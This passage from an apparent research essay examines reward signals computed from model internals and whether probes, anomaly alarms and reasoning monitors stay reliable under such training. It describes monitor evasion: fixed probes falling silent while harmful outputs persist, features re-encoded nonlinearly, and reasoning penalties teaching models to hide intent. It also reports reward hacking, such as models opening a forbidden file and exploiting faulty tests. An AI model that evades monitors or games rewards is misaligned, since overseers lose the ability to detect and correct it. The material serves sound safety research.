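These results concern agents that plan to increase their reward. The feature term in the gradient works without planning. If training differentiates through the score, this term will change a model's features even if the model has no representation of the reward. Conversely, removing the term doesn't prove that a model able to plan around its own training would leave its features unchanged.

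### An experiment that would separate the two routes

The question could be settled by training four versions of one base model on the same problems: with plain GRPO, with RepExp as published, with RepExp on live features, and with a version that passes the gradient through the live bonus. Researchers would save each model's answers before and after training and compute three averages:

- T₀, the bonus of the old answers under the base model's features
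- T₁, the bonus of the new answers under the base model's features
- T₂, the bonus of the new answers under the trained model's features

The difference T₁ − T₀ comes from the text, and T₂ − T₁ comes from the encoding. If the averages T₀, T₁ and T₂ were 0.40, 0.55 and 0.60, the text would account for three quarters of the rise. The test would need a larger λ than RepExp uses in training, because with RepExp's λ eight bonuses always add up to about seven, so the averages can hardly move.

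A plain GRPO run would show how much the encoding drifts without any bonus. The calculation at the start predicts that live features will add little to this drift when the score is a plain number, and more when the gradient passes through the score. If the plain-number version also drifted much further than plain GRPO in the direction that raises the bonus, something important was left out of the calculation.

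A rise in T₁ could reflect new methods or padding, so the text needs a separate test. Researchers could rewrite each correct solution in plain, uniform prose, remove anything irrelevant and recompute the bonus. Mathematicians who didn't know which model wrote each solution could count the distinct methods. If the extra bonus disappeared and the number of methods hadn't grown, the model would have been gaming the reward.

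*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) suggested adding a delusion box to ordinary training environments to see whether agents use it. Here, the box could be a space after the final answer where text affects the bonus but not the checker's result. Training each version with and without this space would show how readily the model fills it with nonsense. Each of RepExp's original runs used eight H100 processors for a day, so three runs of each of the four versions would take about 96 processor-days, or about 192 to train them both with and without the space. Passing gradients through the bonus would require somewhat more compute.

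## Do rewarded features stay readable?

A model can earn a reward honestly and still become harder to oversee, because training may change the features its overseers read. No published experiment appears to have measured this for a novelty bonus. The closest experiments reward or penalise what a feature means, often by passing a gradient through the probe, which puts more direct pressure on the features than RepExp does. The results depend heavily on whether overseers keep using a probe fitted before training or fit a new one afterwards.

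### Training until the probe goes quiet

In September 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen published the most direct test, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. They trained models to be less harmful or more honest, using probes as the only training signal. They trained two models to be less harmful: Mistral 7B, which had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and a version of Llama 3 8B whose tendency to refuse had been removed. They trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, to be more honest.

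At each step, the model answered eight prompts of each kind (for example, eight harmful and eight harmless). A probe scored the model's hidden states at every token of its answers, and the gradient of that score passed back into the model. A second penalty kept the model's word probabilities close to the base model's on ordinary instructions. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. The harmfulness runs lasted 50 steps and the honesty runs lasted 30.

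When the probe for harmfulness stayed fixed, its penalty fell to zero, but the answers remained harmful, scoring above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The hidden states for harmful and harmless text had shifted in the same direction. Suppose harmless tokens score −2, harmful ones score +2, and the probe flags anything above 0. If training lowers every score by 4, harmless tokens score −6 and harmful ones score −2. The probe now flags nothing, although the two kinds are still 4 points apart.

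The team then continued training the probe after each change to the model, using the same labelled texts and the model's current hidden states. The probe's direction turned by up to about 90 degrees over a run, and this time behaviour improved. The honesty test checked whether Qwen, under pressure, contradicted beliefs it stated at other times. Qwen's score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of them.

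Overseers could still read both properties with new linear probes. For harmfulness, the probes reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the two base models. For dishonesty, they reached 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99.

In February 2026, Neel Nanda predicted that regularly refitting the probe during training would be more dangerous than keeping it fixed. He argued that refitting would probably teach the model representations that no probe could easily read, whereas a new probe would probably still work after training against a fixed one. He was right about fixed probes, but refitting did much less damage than he feared. The only sign of damage came when the team discarded the probe after every update and fitted another from scratch. Harmfulness then became harder to read at some of the later layers, although a new probe at the best layer still reached 0.84 to 0.90.

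The models were small, the runs were short, and each run targeted a single property. The penalty also discouraged unwanted behavior without rewarding any particular alternative. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama model defined a "bomb" as an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers in the selected models, and many answers, especially from Mistral, were broken text.

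In another harmless recipe of this kind, a new probe gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The team computed the AUC figures by feeding labelled texts through the trained model, so they show that the network still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text. A probe might do worse at catching harmful answers that the trained model still writes. On material from the honesty test, the new probes' AUC was only 0.69 to 0.72, though the base model's was already low at 0.73.

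### The old probe and the new one

A company that already uses a probe will want to know whether it still works. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in November by rerunning the harmfulness experiment at Goodfire. They distinguish five levels of monitoring: reusing the old probe, fitting a new linear probe, fitting a nonlinear one, trying another layer, and having a separate model judge the text. If only the later levels work, the property is still detectable, but the existing probe has failed.

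In another task, the team had Qwen3.5-9B combine numbers to reach a target that was stored in a file it had been told not to open. After ordinary GRPO training, the model opened the file every time. Penalising the internal signs of opening it nearly eliminated the cheating, whether or not a gradient passed through the score.

| Training | Measure | Old probe afterwards | New linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
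| Harmfulness, gradient through the probe, 50 updates | AUC | 0.58–0.64 | 0.84–0.86 |
| Harmfulness, gradient through the probe, 400 updates (Mistral) | AUC | 0.30 | 0.83–0.87 |
| Forbidden file, gradient through the score, 150 updates | Balanced accuracy | 0.57 | 0.97–0.98 |
| Forbidden file, no gradient through the score, 150 updates | Balanced accuracy | 0.87–0.90 | 0.97–0.98 |

Before training, the old probes scored 0.87 for harmfulness and 0.98 for the forbidden file, compared with 0.5 for guessing on either measure. When the harmfulness probe's score was used in the reward only as a number, with no gradient through it, the probe's AUC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. This fits the two-term gradient in the previous section, since only a gradient through the score puts direct pressure on the features.

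Resetting the old probe's threshold would not have repaired it, because after 400 updates it usually ranked harmful answers below harmless ones. AUC depends only on this ranking, so shifting every score by the same amount would not change the AUC. Old probes at other layers were little help, because they lost accuracy from about layer 6 onward. The penalty acted at layer 19, but its gradient passed back through the earlier layers and reached their weights too.

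In another run, Fel and colleagues added a gradient through a probe on the live features to a penalty computed from a frozen copy of the model. This lowered the old probe's AUC from 0.82 to 0.67 in Mistral and from 0.84 to 0.74 in Llama. Because both versions aimed to reduce the same behaviour, this comparison is the best evidence that the gradient through the features causes most of the decline in the probe's performance.

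A rewarded feature can also move a long way without disabling the probe. When the reward came from the frozen copy, the direction separating harmful from harmless text turned by about 50 degrees in Mistral, yet the old probe still scored 0.84. An overseer who measured only the angle would have expected the probe to fail. The harmfulness comparisons used one run per setting, so small differences between settings may be due to chance.

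### How frequent refitting can hide a feature

Nanda's prediction came true in a toy network from the same paper. The network classified inputs using six permitted features and an unwanted one. At regular intervals during training, the researchers deleted the direction that carried the unwanted feature.

When they did this every 20 steps or less often, the model had time to build a new linear encoding, and a linear probe could explain at least 90% of the unwanted feature's variance. When they did it every 10 steps or more often, a linear probe could explain at most 1.4%, but a small nonlinear network could explain 99%. The model was still using the feature, since its accuracy was 80% and the best possible without the feature was 65%.

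The network had stored the feature as something close to a product. For example, suppose the unwanted feature u and a permitted feature c are each +1 or −1, and the hidden state is (c, uc). The hidden state is then (1, 1) or (−1, −1) when u is +1, and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) when u is −1. Both pairs average to (0, 0) and no straight line separates them, so a linear probe fails, but multiplying the two entries always recovers u.

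Something similar happened in the image model DINOv2. At one layer, the researchers repeatedly removed the difference in average hidden state between pictures with land backgrounds and those with water backgrounds. A new linear probe at that layer reached an AUC of only 0.59, while a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98.

Deleting a direction is harsher than penalising a score, and the language models showed little sign of this kind of encoding. A nonlinear probe scored only 0.02 to 0.04 higher than a linear one at detecting harmfulness, and the gain was similar in a model trained without the penalty. Still, an overseer whose new linear probe fails should try a nonlinear one before concluding that the property is gone.

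### Probes after a frozen-feature reward

RLFR is closer to RepExp because it took its features from a frozen copy of the model. Prasad and colleagues used probes on those features to reward corrections of false claims. The probes still worked on the trained model's own hidden states, so a developer can run that model without keeping the base model loaded for the probes.

The probes also remained useful in practice. The share of successful corrections kept rising as the probes were used to choose among more of the trained model's candidates. It would have levelled off if the probes could no longer distinguish good corrections from bad ones.

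In its announcement, Goodfire concludes that changing behaviour was far easier for the model than changing its representations. The experiment can't support that comparison, because with the frozen copy the model got no reward for changing its representations. The experiment does show that the probes it used can still work well after a few hundred steps of training with its reward. It doesn't cover probes for other properties, such as deception, that an overseer might also depend on.

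### What ordinary training does to monitors

A novelty bonus could look harmful simply because all training makes probes go out of date. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) measured how often this happens in ordinary updates. Duan used two models and probes for four subjects, including harmful requests and personal information, and applied the unchanged probes after each update, in 2,520 combinations of model, probe, layer, update and random seed.

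Compressing a model rarely affected the probes, but their AUC fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases after fine-tuning with LoRA and in 54% when the fine-tuned model was also compressed. Across all the updates, AUC fell that much in 57% of cases for probes for personal information and in 8% for probes related to refusal. New probes recovered most of the loss. In a smaller test, realigning the new hidden states with the old ones, which requires no labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it.

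Duan studied supervised fine-tuning. There is less evidence on reinforcement learning, and it is more mixed. In the coding run described in the first section, refitting the probe recovered only about half of its lost accuracy, so ordinary reinforcement learning, with no reward for internal features, had made the property harder for even a new probe to read. By contrast, the hidden states of some reinforcement-learning checkpoints hardly changed.

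A monitor can also keep working after training that greatly changes a model's behaviour. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, studied GPT-OSS-20B during training in a coding environment with faulty tests. The model could pass some tests by returning an object that evaluated as equal to any expected answer. They built their monitor before this training, from examples of cheating written by another model. It summarises the sequence of hidden states, so it is more complex than a linear probe.

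Over 360 steps, the model went from almost never cheating to cheating often. The monitor, applied unchanged to 553 of the model's answers, flagged every answer labelled as cheating and 14 that were not. A separate judge found cheating-related passages in ten of those 14. On single tokens, the monitor had an AUC of 0.995 and outperformed a linear probe fitted to the same data.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu also used the monitor in training and extended the runs to 720 steps. The monitor still flagged nearly all of a fixed set of cheating answers after training if it had only adjusted the reward, but it no longer flagged them if a gradient had passed through it. Goodfire found the same difference with another model and another kind of monitor.

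Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) may also become less useful. In *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a model that reads images and text, then kept them fixed while the model went through 200 steps of GRPO. Features for stock reasoning phrases became harder to distinguish from features for evidence in the picture. On one dataset, the measured separation between the two kinds fell by 58% to 70%, depending on the SAE. Some of this may be because the SAEs went out of date as the model changed, much as an unchanged probe does.

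Because the baseline varies this much, a lower probe score after RepExp would be weak evidence that RepExp caused the drop. Researchers would have to compare it with the score after plain GRPO on the same problems.

### A bonus for what an alarm looks for

An overseer who can't predict what misbehaviour will look like may use an anomaly alarm instead of a probe. The alarm records the hidden states behind ordinary answers and flags any answer whose hidden state lies unusually far from them. A standard measure is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

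D²(h) = (h − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − m)

Here m is the mean of the ordinary hidden states and S is their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction. A step of length 2 from the mean gives a score of 1 in a direction with variance 4, but a score of 4 in a direction with variance 1. So the alarm responds most to movement in directions where ordinary hidden states vary little.

An elliptical bonus measures nearly the same thing. For n reference vectors, and with the constant λ small,

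hᵀ(λI + h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₙhₙᵀ)⁻¹h ≈ (1/n) hᵀM⁻¹h

where M is the average of the matrices hᵢhᵢᵀ. M is what the covariance matrix would be without subtracting the mean, so the elliptical bonus is an uncentred Mahalanobis distance, squared and divided by n. RepExp subtracts the group's mean first, which removes even that difference. It also includes the answer being scored in the reference set. This changes a score of e against the other answers to e/(1 + e), but leaves their order the same.

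A novelty bonus therefore rewards a model for the quality that an anomaly alarm flags. The practical effect on an alarm has to be inferred, since no one seems to have run one on a model trained this way. Suppose ordinary hidden states follow a normal distribution in two dimensions, and the overseer sets the alarm to fire on 1% of them. If training doubles the variance in both directions, the alarm fires on 10% of ordinary answers. In 32 dimensions, the number RepExp uses in most of its training experiments, the same doubling would make it fire on about 73%. The overseer could raise the threshold until the rate was 1% again, but a hidden state would then have to lie about 41% farther from the mean to trigger the alarm.

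Probes could suffer as well, because the same formula appears in the error of a linear fit. If a linear rule is fitted to a set of vectors by ordinary regression, the variance of its prediction for a new vector h is

σ² hᵀ(h₁h₁ᵀ + … + hₙhₙᵀ)⁻¹h

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels. Imagine 100 training vectors of length 1 along one direction and four along another at right angles. The standard error of the prediction is σ/10 along the first direction and σ/2 along the second. If a bonus used a probe's own training examples as its reference set, it would pay most for answers on which the probe was least reliable. Most probes use a slightly different kind of fit, so for them the relationship is only approximate.

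RepExp is much milder than these examples because its reference set is the group of answers to the same prompt. A model can vary its answers within a group while staying inside the range of its answers across all prompts. Suppose 90% of the variance in each direction comes from differences between prompts and 10% from differences between answers to the same prompt. Doubling the variance between answers to the same prompt raises the total by a tenth. The alarm that fired on 1% of ordinary answers would then fire on 1.5% of answers in two dimensions and about 3% in 32.

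RepExp also gives very little reward for greater variety overall. With its usual settings, the eight bonuses in a group add up to about seven however far apart the answers are, so an answer gains mainly by standing out more than the others in its group. DEPO is closer to an anomaly detector, because it compares each new pair of answers with a growing record of past ones. The extra variety might even help overseers who refit their probes, since a wider range of examples would leave fewer directions poorly covered.

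### Evidence from written reasoning

Written reasoning is a similar case, because overseers read it for the same purpose and developers have accidentally trained on it. Suppose a developer mistakenly applies a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. Before the penalty, the model takes shortcuts on 40 tasks in 100 and mentions 30 of them. Afterwards, it takes shortcuts on 38 and mentions 10. An overseer who read only the reasoning would think that shortcuts had fallen by two thirds, much as the fixed probe in the ETH Zurich and Tübingen study gave a false impression of success. In OpenAI's 2025 experiment, described earlier, a penalty on "bad thoughts" similarly taught a model to hide its intent.

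Anthropic made a mistake of this kind, with uncertain results. According to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a 2026 blog post, a technical error exposed the model's reasoning to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. The error affected Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, but only in computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks and a small set of science and mathematics environments. Commenters added that Opus 4.7 and, to a much lesser extent, Opus 4.8 were also affected. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning in a much smaller number of Opus 4.6 episodes.

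Readers disagreed about whether this did any harm. One argued that what the model wrote while working wouldn't have mattered, because such tasks are scored on the result. Others replied that a reward model judging the whole transcript could easily have penalized a stated plan to cheat. Anthropic found no significant difference between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in tests of stealth and how well monitors could follow the models' reasoning, even though Opus 4.8 had much less of this exposure. This suggests the effect was small, but the two models may differ in other ways.

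One of the post's writers believes Anthropic's models reveal less of their thinking than OpenAI's, but he doesn't think the accidents caused most of the gap. He suspects that training on final answers also affects the reasoning, because the models sometimes reason in the answer and don't clearly separate the two. The accidents are better evidence that it is hard to keep a signal out of training, since the larger error went unnoticed across several models.

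The post suggests checking for such errors by changing the reasoning in random transcripts and seeing whether the reward changes. Similarly, a developer who believes a novelty bonus uses frozen features could check by scoring the same texts early and late in training, with the same reference answers and projection. If the scores differ, the bonus is computed from live features.

Mao and colleagues found that written reasoning can become less useful even when nobody penalises it. They trained the image-and-text model Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO to give safer answers. GPT-4o read the model's reasoning and predicted whether it met a separate standard for safety and openness to audit. The monitorability score is GPT-4o's success rate on reasoning that met the standard times its success rate on reasoning that didn't, so random guessing would score 0.25.

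| Training step | Safety reward | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.617 | 0.648 |
| About 80 | Rising | 0.685 |
| 200 | 0.852 | 0.394 |

Someone who checked only through step 80 would have concluded that training was slightly improving oversight. This was a single run, and the measure can't distinguish reasoning that hides something from reasoning that has become shorter.

The team then used interpretability in training to undo the damage. They penalised SAE features for stock phrases whenever those features became more active than in the original model, with a gradient through the live features, and added feedback that encouraged concrete visual evidence. The resulting model scored 0.561 for monitorability, compared with 0.394 for plain GRPO. But training with their method stopped near step 100, while the plain GRPO run continued to step 200, so part of the gap may come from the shorter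 training. They also measured the internal improvement on the same features they had trained on, so that measurement is not a held-out check.

These findings matter for RepExp because it averages hidden states over the whole answer, including any worked solution, so it already trains on written reasoning indirectly. The bonus doesn't penalise a model for admitting to a shortcut, so it gives the model no particular reason to hide one. But it could favour reasoning that is harder to follow if confusing steps make an answer's hidden states unusual.

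### A direct test for novelty bonuses

Ustaomeroglu and Qu's faulty coding environment would suit a direct test, because plain reinforcement learning there produces real cheating that an older monitor can catch. Researchers could train GPT-OSS-20B in three ways: with the ordinary reward alone, with RepExp's bonus added, and with a bonus for improbable text that is computed without using hidden states. The third version would help show whether any damage comes from rewarding novelty in hidden states or from encouraging variety in general.

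Before training, they would fit probes for cheating and for a few unrelated properties, train an SAE, and set an anomaly alarm to fire on 1% of ordinary answers. At several points during training, they would run one fixed set of texts through all three models, so that any difference in the readings came from how the models encode text. They would then repeat the readings on each model's own answers, which a monitor has to judge in use.

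Suppose the old probe for cheating starts at an AUC of 0.95 and falls to 0.90 after ordinary training and 0.84 with RepExp. The bonus would account for 0.06 of the loss. If a new linear probe recovered 0.95 in both models, overseers would mainly need to refit their probes more often. If only a nonlinear probe recovered it, linear probes would no longer be enough, and if neither did, the layer might have lost the information. Each training method would need several runs. If the AUC varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02, three runs of each method would give a standard error of about 0.016 for the difference, enough to detect a gap of 0.06 but not one of 0.02.

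RepExp withholds its bonus when every answer in a group is wrong. The environment would also remove this protection, one of several in RepExp, because its faulty tests mark successful cheating as right. The bonus could then reward a new way to cheat. The original monitor was trained on three known ways to cheat, and the experiment would show whether it detects a fourth.

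## Does this turn interpretability into a tool for capability?

Critics also object to the purpose of rewards computed from hidden states. They worry that tools meant for checking models will mainly be used to make them stronger. That worry combines three claims: that hidden states help developers train stronger models, that interpretability research made this possible, and that the practice makes interpretability less useful as a check. These claims need separate tests because, for example, hidden states could improve training even if interpretability research contributed nothing and oversight didn't suffer.

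### Do hidden states make stronger models?

The evidence that rewards based on internal features improve a model's performance comes from small models. On AIME 2024, RepExp with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen needed 80 attempts per problem to match GRPO's result with 256. RLFR reduced hallucinations by 58% in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma, which made the model more accurate about facts but not more capable in general. The strongest current models already solve nearly all AIME problems, so a gain on that test is weak evidence that the same bonus would help them.

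Comparing RepExp with plain GRPO also overstates what hidden states contribute, because developers can encourage variety without them. RepExp's lead is smaller over Unlikeliness, which doesn't use hidden states. Nobody has compared RepExp with Takashiro and colleagues' method, which doesn't use them either. RepExp's training steps are also slower, so a developer could run more steps of plain GRPO in the same time.

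It is hard to predict whether larger models would gain more. When Tuyls and colleagues used hidden states to choose among finished answers, stronger models benefited most, which suggests that the method could improve with scale, but that experiment involved no training. For now, the first claim holds for small models that get many attempts at a problem, and it hasn't been tested on the models that worry critics most.

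### What a novelty bonus owes to interpretability

RepExp would work even if nobody had ever labelled a feature. Its bonus depends only on the lengths of the vectors and the angles between them, so it stays the same if a rotation R turns all of them together:

(Rh)ᵀ(RΣRᵀ)⁻¹(Rh) = hᵀΣ⁻¹h

In the running example, a quarter turn moves the common answers from (1, 0) to (0, 1) and the odd one from (0, 1) to (−1, 0). The bonuses stay the same, at 1/4 for the common answers and 1/2 for the odd one. But a probe that reads the first entry gives the common answers a score of 1 before the turn and 0 after it. The probe works only if someone has found the direction that represents the property, and interpretability researchers work on finding such directions.

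The method's history is further evidence that the second claim is mostly false for novelty bonuses. Elliptical bonuses come from statistics and from research on game-playing agents, and Pathak and colleagues were already measuring novelty in learned features in 2017.

Feature rewards come much closer to turning interpretability into a tool for capability. McGrath writes that Goodfire's programme of intentional design relies fundamentally on interpretability tools, because developers can't connect a plain-language instruction to part of a model until they have identified that part. One of his aims is to let models learn more from each piece of feedback. A score measures only how good an answer was, but a comment such as "stop talking like a pirate" also specifies what to change, and interpretability tools would translate the comment into changes to particular features. If this works, it should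 make training more efficient for almost any skill, so better interpretability would directly produce more capable models.

Even these methods depend on interpretability research to different degrees. RLFR's probes are classifiers trained on labelled examples, and as Nanda points out, a reward model with a linear readout has much the same form. Developers could have built something like RLFR without sparse autoencoders or a detailed account of how Gemma works. The gradient-sorting method that McGrath describes, however, requires labelled features.

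### The debate over publishing in 2023

In 2023, researchers argued about whether publishing interpretability research would speed up AI development. Hobbhahn and Chan (2023), in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, thought there was no general answer. They recommended showing work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely. They also thought findings more useful for alignment would probably be more useful for capabilities. If so, the lack of harm so far was weak reassurance, since interpretability might not yet have been good enough to help anyone. They added that a few publications would account for most of the impact, so harmless minor papers wouldn't show that a major one was safe.

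In *If interpretability research goes well it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares (2023) supported interpretability research but wanted researchers to stop publishing if they came close to insights that could advance the most capable models. He proposed a network of people at different organisations who would share results freely and promise not to use them for capabilities. He didn't think the field was close to such insights yet, and he considered it far more urgent to keep direct capabilities research private.

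Others thought secrecy would sacrifice too much. One reader of Soares's post compared interpretability tools to open-source software, which improves because thousands of people use it, complain and make small changes. The reader would accept AI capabilities arriving six months sooner if, within five years, everyone could easily look inside their models. Another reported an opposing argument that as models become more expensive, trial and error with their design becomes harder to afford, so capabilities researchers may start looking to interpretability for ideas.

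Another argument for caution was that capabilities are easier to improve than alignment and attract more researchers, so any general insight will mostly help capabilities. But one more way to improve capabilities may add little if many already exist, while a single workable approach to alignment could be worth a great deal. It is therefore uncertain which would benefit more, even if capabilities researchers use interpretability more often.

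Nanda anticipated the present dispute in the debate. He cared less about publication than about which research people chose to do, and said he would be sad if the field gave the highest status to making models better. Yet he thought it was important to try using interpretability to assist reinforcement learning from human feedback. He expected this to help both capabilities and alignment, and wanted to know whether it would break the interpretability tools and make failures more subtle. The experiments in the previous section partly answer that question.

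### Induction heads and the search for cheaper attention

The worry in 2023 stemmed from Anthropic's research on induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If "Kylemore Manor" appears in a text and "Kylemore" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Manor" next. The mechanism depends on attention, which compares each token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons for a text of n tokens grows roughly with n².

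H3, an architecture published in December 2022, replaced most attention with a state space model, which carries information forward in a running summary. Its compute grows roughly with n log n, where n is the number of tokens, while attention's grows with n². For 8,192 tokens, n² is about 67 million and n log₂ n is about 106,000, though the real saving also depends on constant factors that these figures leave out.

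H3's developers tested the less compute-intensive design on associative recall to find out what it was missing. In this task, a model receives pairs such as a–2, c–4 and b–3, then receives a again and has to output 2. Their sketch of how attention solves the task drew on Anthropic's paper. A successor, *Hyena Hierarchy*, used design tests "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability". When H3 appeared, alarm among AI safety researchers on Twitter helped prompt Hobbhahn and Chan's post.

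*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as a real example of a concern that had been mostly theoretical, but describes neither architecture as likely to speed up AI much. Chan replied that developers had credited interpretability with advances before, but he knew of none that had lasted as models grew, so he thought H3 should change few minds.

Hazy Research's *Zoology (Blogpost 1)* (December 2023) later compared attention with a family of more efficient designs that includes H3 and Hyena. An attention model with 70 million parameters beat a 1.4-billion-parameter model from that family at associative recall. The tests inspired by interpretability had exposed a real weakness, but the new designs had not overcome it.

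Mamba, a later architecture in the same line, was a more serious case because it matched the training efficiency of good transformers (the standard attention-based design) and generated text with less compute. Its developers also cited interpretability as an inspiration and tested it on the induction task. Chan had argued that such advances were very unlikely to improve frontier models, and he then wrote that this argument had become substantially weaker. He still gave interpretability little credit, because researchers had long studied how models perform toy tasks. Hazy Research likewise notes that associative recall has a long history in machine learning.

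Later experiments that intervened on the networks' internals found that transformers and Based, a design that combines a small window of attention with layers that need less compute, both store the pairs with induction heads. H3 and Hyena failed the task, while Mamba nearly succeeded. Interpretability gave designers a useful test and later helped explain why some architectures passed it, but nobody has shown that these architectures would have been developed later without it.

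### From publishing research to selling training

Since then, leading interpretability teams have turned toward practical uses. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues announced that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Lindsey reports a similar change at Anthropic. Both teams describe their new work mainly in terms of safety. The dispute centered on Goodfire because it proposed to build a business on using interpretability in training.

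In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The announcement, *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, describes two main uses for the company's platform. One is scientific discovery, such as finding a new class of Alzheimer's markers by studying a biological model. The other is intentional design, which includes monitoring models and, increasingly, training them. Goodfire said it was looking for partners building "high-stakes or frontier systems".

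McGrath published his essay on intentional design the same day. He compares conventional training to selective breeding and intentional design to genetic engineering, and argues that training results would give interpretability a measure of progress that people care about, which it has lacked. By that measure, a tool is better if it helps developers produce the model they want. This is close to the culture Nanda had hoped to avoid in 2023. It could also favour tools that are good at changing models over those that are good at detecting misbehaviour, since developers can measure the first kind of success much more easily.

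One critic wrote that Goodfire's whole value now lay in measuring misalignment with interpretability and then training against the measurement. The critic expected this to make interpretability harder overall. The critic also reasoned that Goodfire's investors must expect large profits, and that the most obvious source was training for frontier laboratories. If those laboratories didn't become customers, the critic thought one of them would probably buy the company.

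McGrath, who co-founded Goodfire, replied that leading AI companies would be terrible customers. There are few of them, each would want exclusive rights, and any deal would be large enough to give the buyer a strong incentive to develop the technique itself. Goodfire would also find it hard to integrate its methods into their systems without revealing how the methods worked. He said the company was not working on self-improving superintelligence, and that he would endorse these techniques in a frontier training run only if someone found a strong solution to the problem of using interpretability for both training and testing.

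He declined to promise that Goodfire would never work with leading companies. It might want to sell them monitors, which he considered almost certainly harmless, or methods that improved alignment while adding only a small, limited gain in capability. He also admitted that he hadn't worked out how a technique that met his standard would reach the models where it mattered. His reply gives commercial reasons to doubt the critic's prediction and a conditional promise about safety. Those commercial reasons could change even if the company's intentions stayed the same.

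Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, suggested a stricter standard in the 2023 debate, which was that people who work on risky research should have no stake in the potential windfall. A company funded by venture capital can't meet that standard, however careful its staff are.

By November 2026, events had partly confirmed the critic's expectations. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, had spoken with Goodfire several times as staff tried to understand security breaches that the company's AI had caused. The price would have been at least four times Goodfire's February valuation. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable without the deal, which could mean more useful or worth more money.

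On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would examine its models and safeguards. Goodfire's researchers will study model internals to monitor and debug training runs and to improve alignment. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but is glad that OpenAI is getting the help.

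The arrangement brings Goodfire into a frontier laboratory's training process, as the critic predicted. But the work described is monitoring and repair, which puts far less pressure on the monitors than computing rewards from hidden states would. Goodfire's other recent work is similar. *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) presents probes that detect cheating as it happens. Ai2, a research institute that publishes open models, reports that Goodfire used its training software to trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and test fixes that preserved broader capability gains.

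### How hard would it be to add such a reward?

Nanda gave another reason not to worry about near-term use. Frontier laboratories have highly optimised training systems, and he thought changing them to use model internals would be a great deal of trouble. He expected laboratories to do it only for major gains and with serious political will.

A critic objected that developers could just run the model, apply a probe to its hidden states and add the result to the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be only fairly annoying to implement. Developers could apply the probe while the model writes, or run the finished answer through the model again and apply it then. The second option is easier to build but takes more computation. Nanda still thought companies had good reason to avoid extra complexity, because training is delicate and mistakes are expensive. Another participant estimated that the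 change would take at most a few days and carry little risk, since a probe needs almost no memory or computation. Nanda thought regularly refitting the probe would be very hard, but this participant disagreed.

Reading each token again with a frozen copy of the model adds about a quarter to the computation. For a model with N parameters, generating a token takes about 2N arithmetic operations and training on it takes about 6N, so the second pass adds about 2N to a total of 8N. RepExp's measured increase was higher, at 37%, partly because arithmetic isn't the only thing that takes time, but it is of the same order of magnitude.

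Other parts of the system already exist. Google has deployed probes on its Gemini models, and RepExp's code is a public add-on to a widely available training library. In February 2026, Goodfire published an article on collecting activations from a model with a trillion parameters. Engineering difficulty may delay the use of such rewards, but it looks like a poor long-term safeguard.

The safer designs are easier to build. A score that enters the reward as a plain number leaves the gradient calculation unchanged, while passing a gradient through a probe means changing the most delicate part of the system. However, live features are faster, which favours the less safe designs.

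### What laboratories have said

Laboratories disclose more about monitoring than about training. Anthropic has stated clearly that it never trained Claude Mythos Preview directly on feature activations, but that statement doesn't commit the company to the same practice with later models. McGrath acknowledges that intentional design is in tension with using interpretability as a test set, a plan that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, discusses in *The Urgency of Interpretability*.

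Anthropic now has more reason to protect that test. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team is therefore focusing on monitors that read hidden states and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

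Nanda, of Google DeepMind, said in February 2026 that he would be very surprised to see frontier developers train on internals in the near future. This was a personal forecast, not company policy. He also pointed out that safety researchers already study such training, including some in Anthropic's fellowship programme and at the research organisation FAR.AI.

### Do capability rewards spare the audits?

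The third claim, that this kind of training weakens interpretability as a check, depends partly on what the reward is for. Nanda guesses that capability rewards do less damage, and gives as examples cleaner code and adapting better to a user's language and culture. An overseer looking for deception has little need to read either property.

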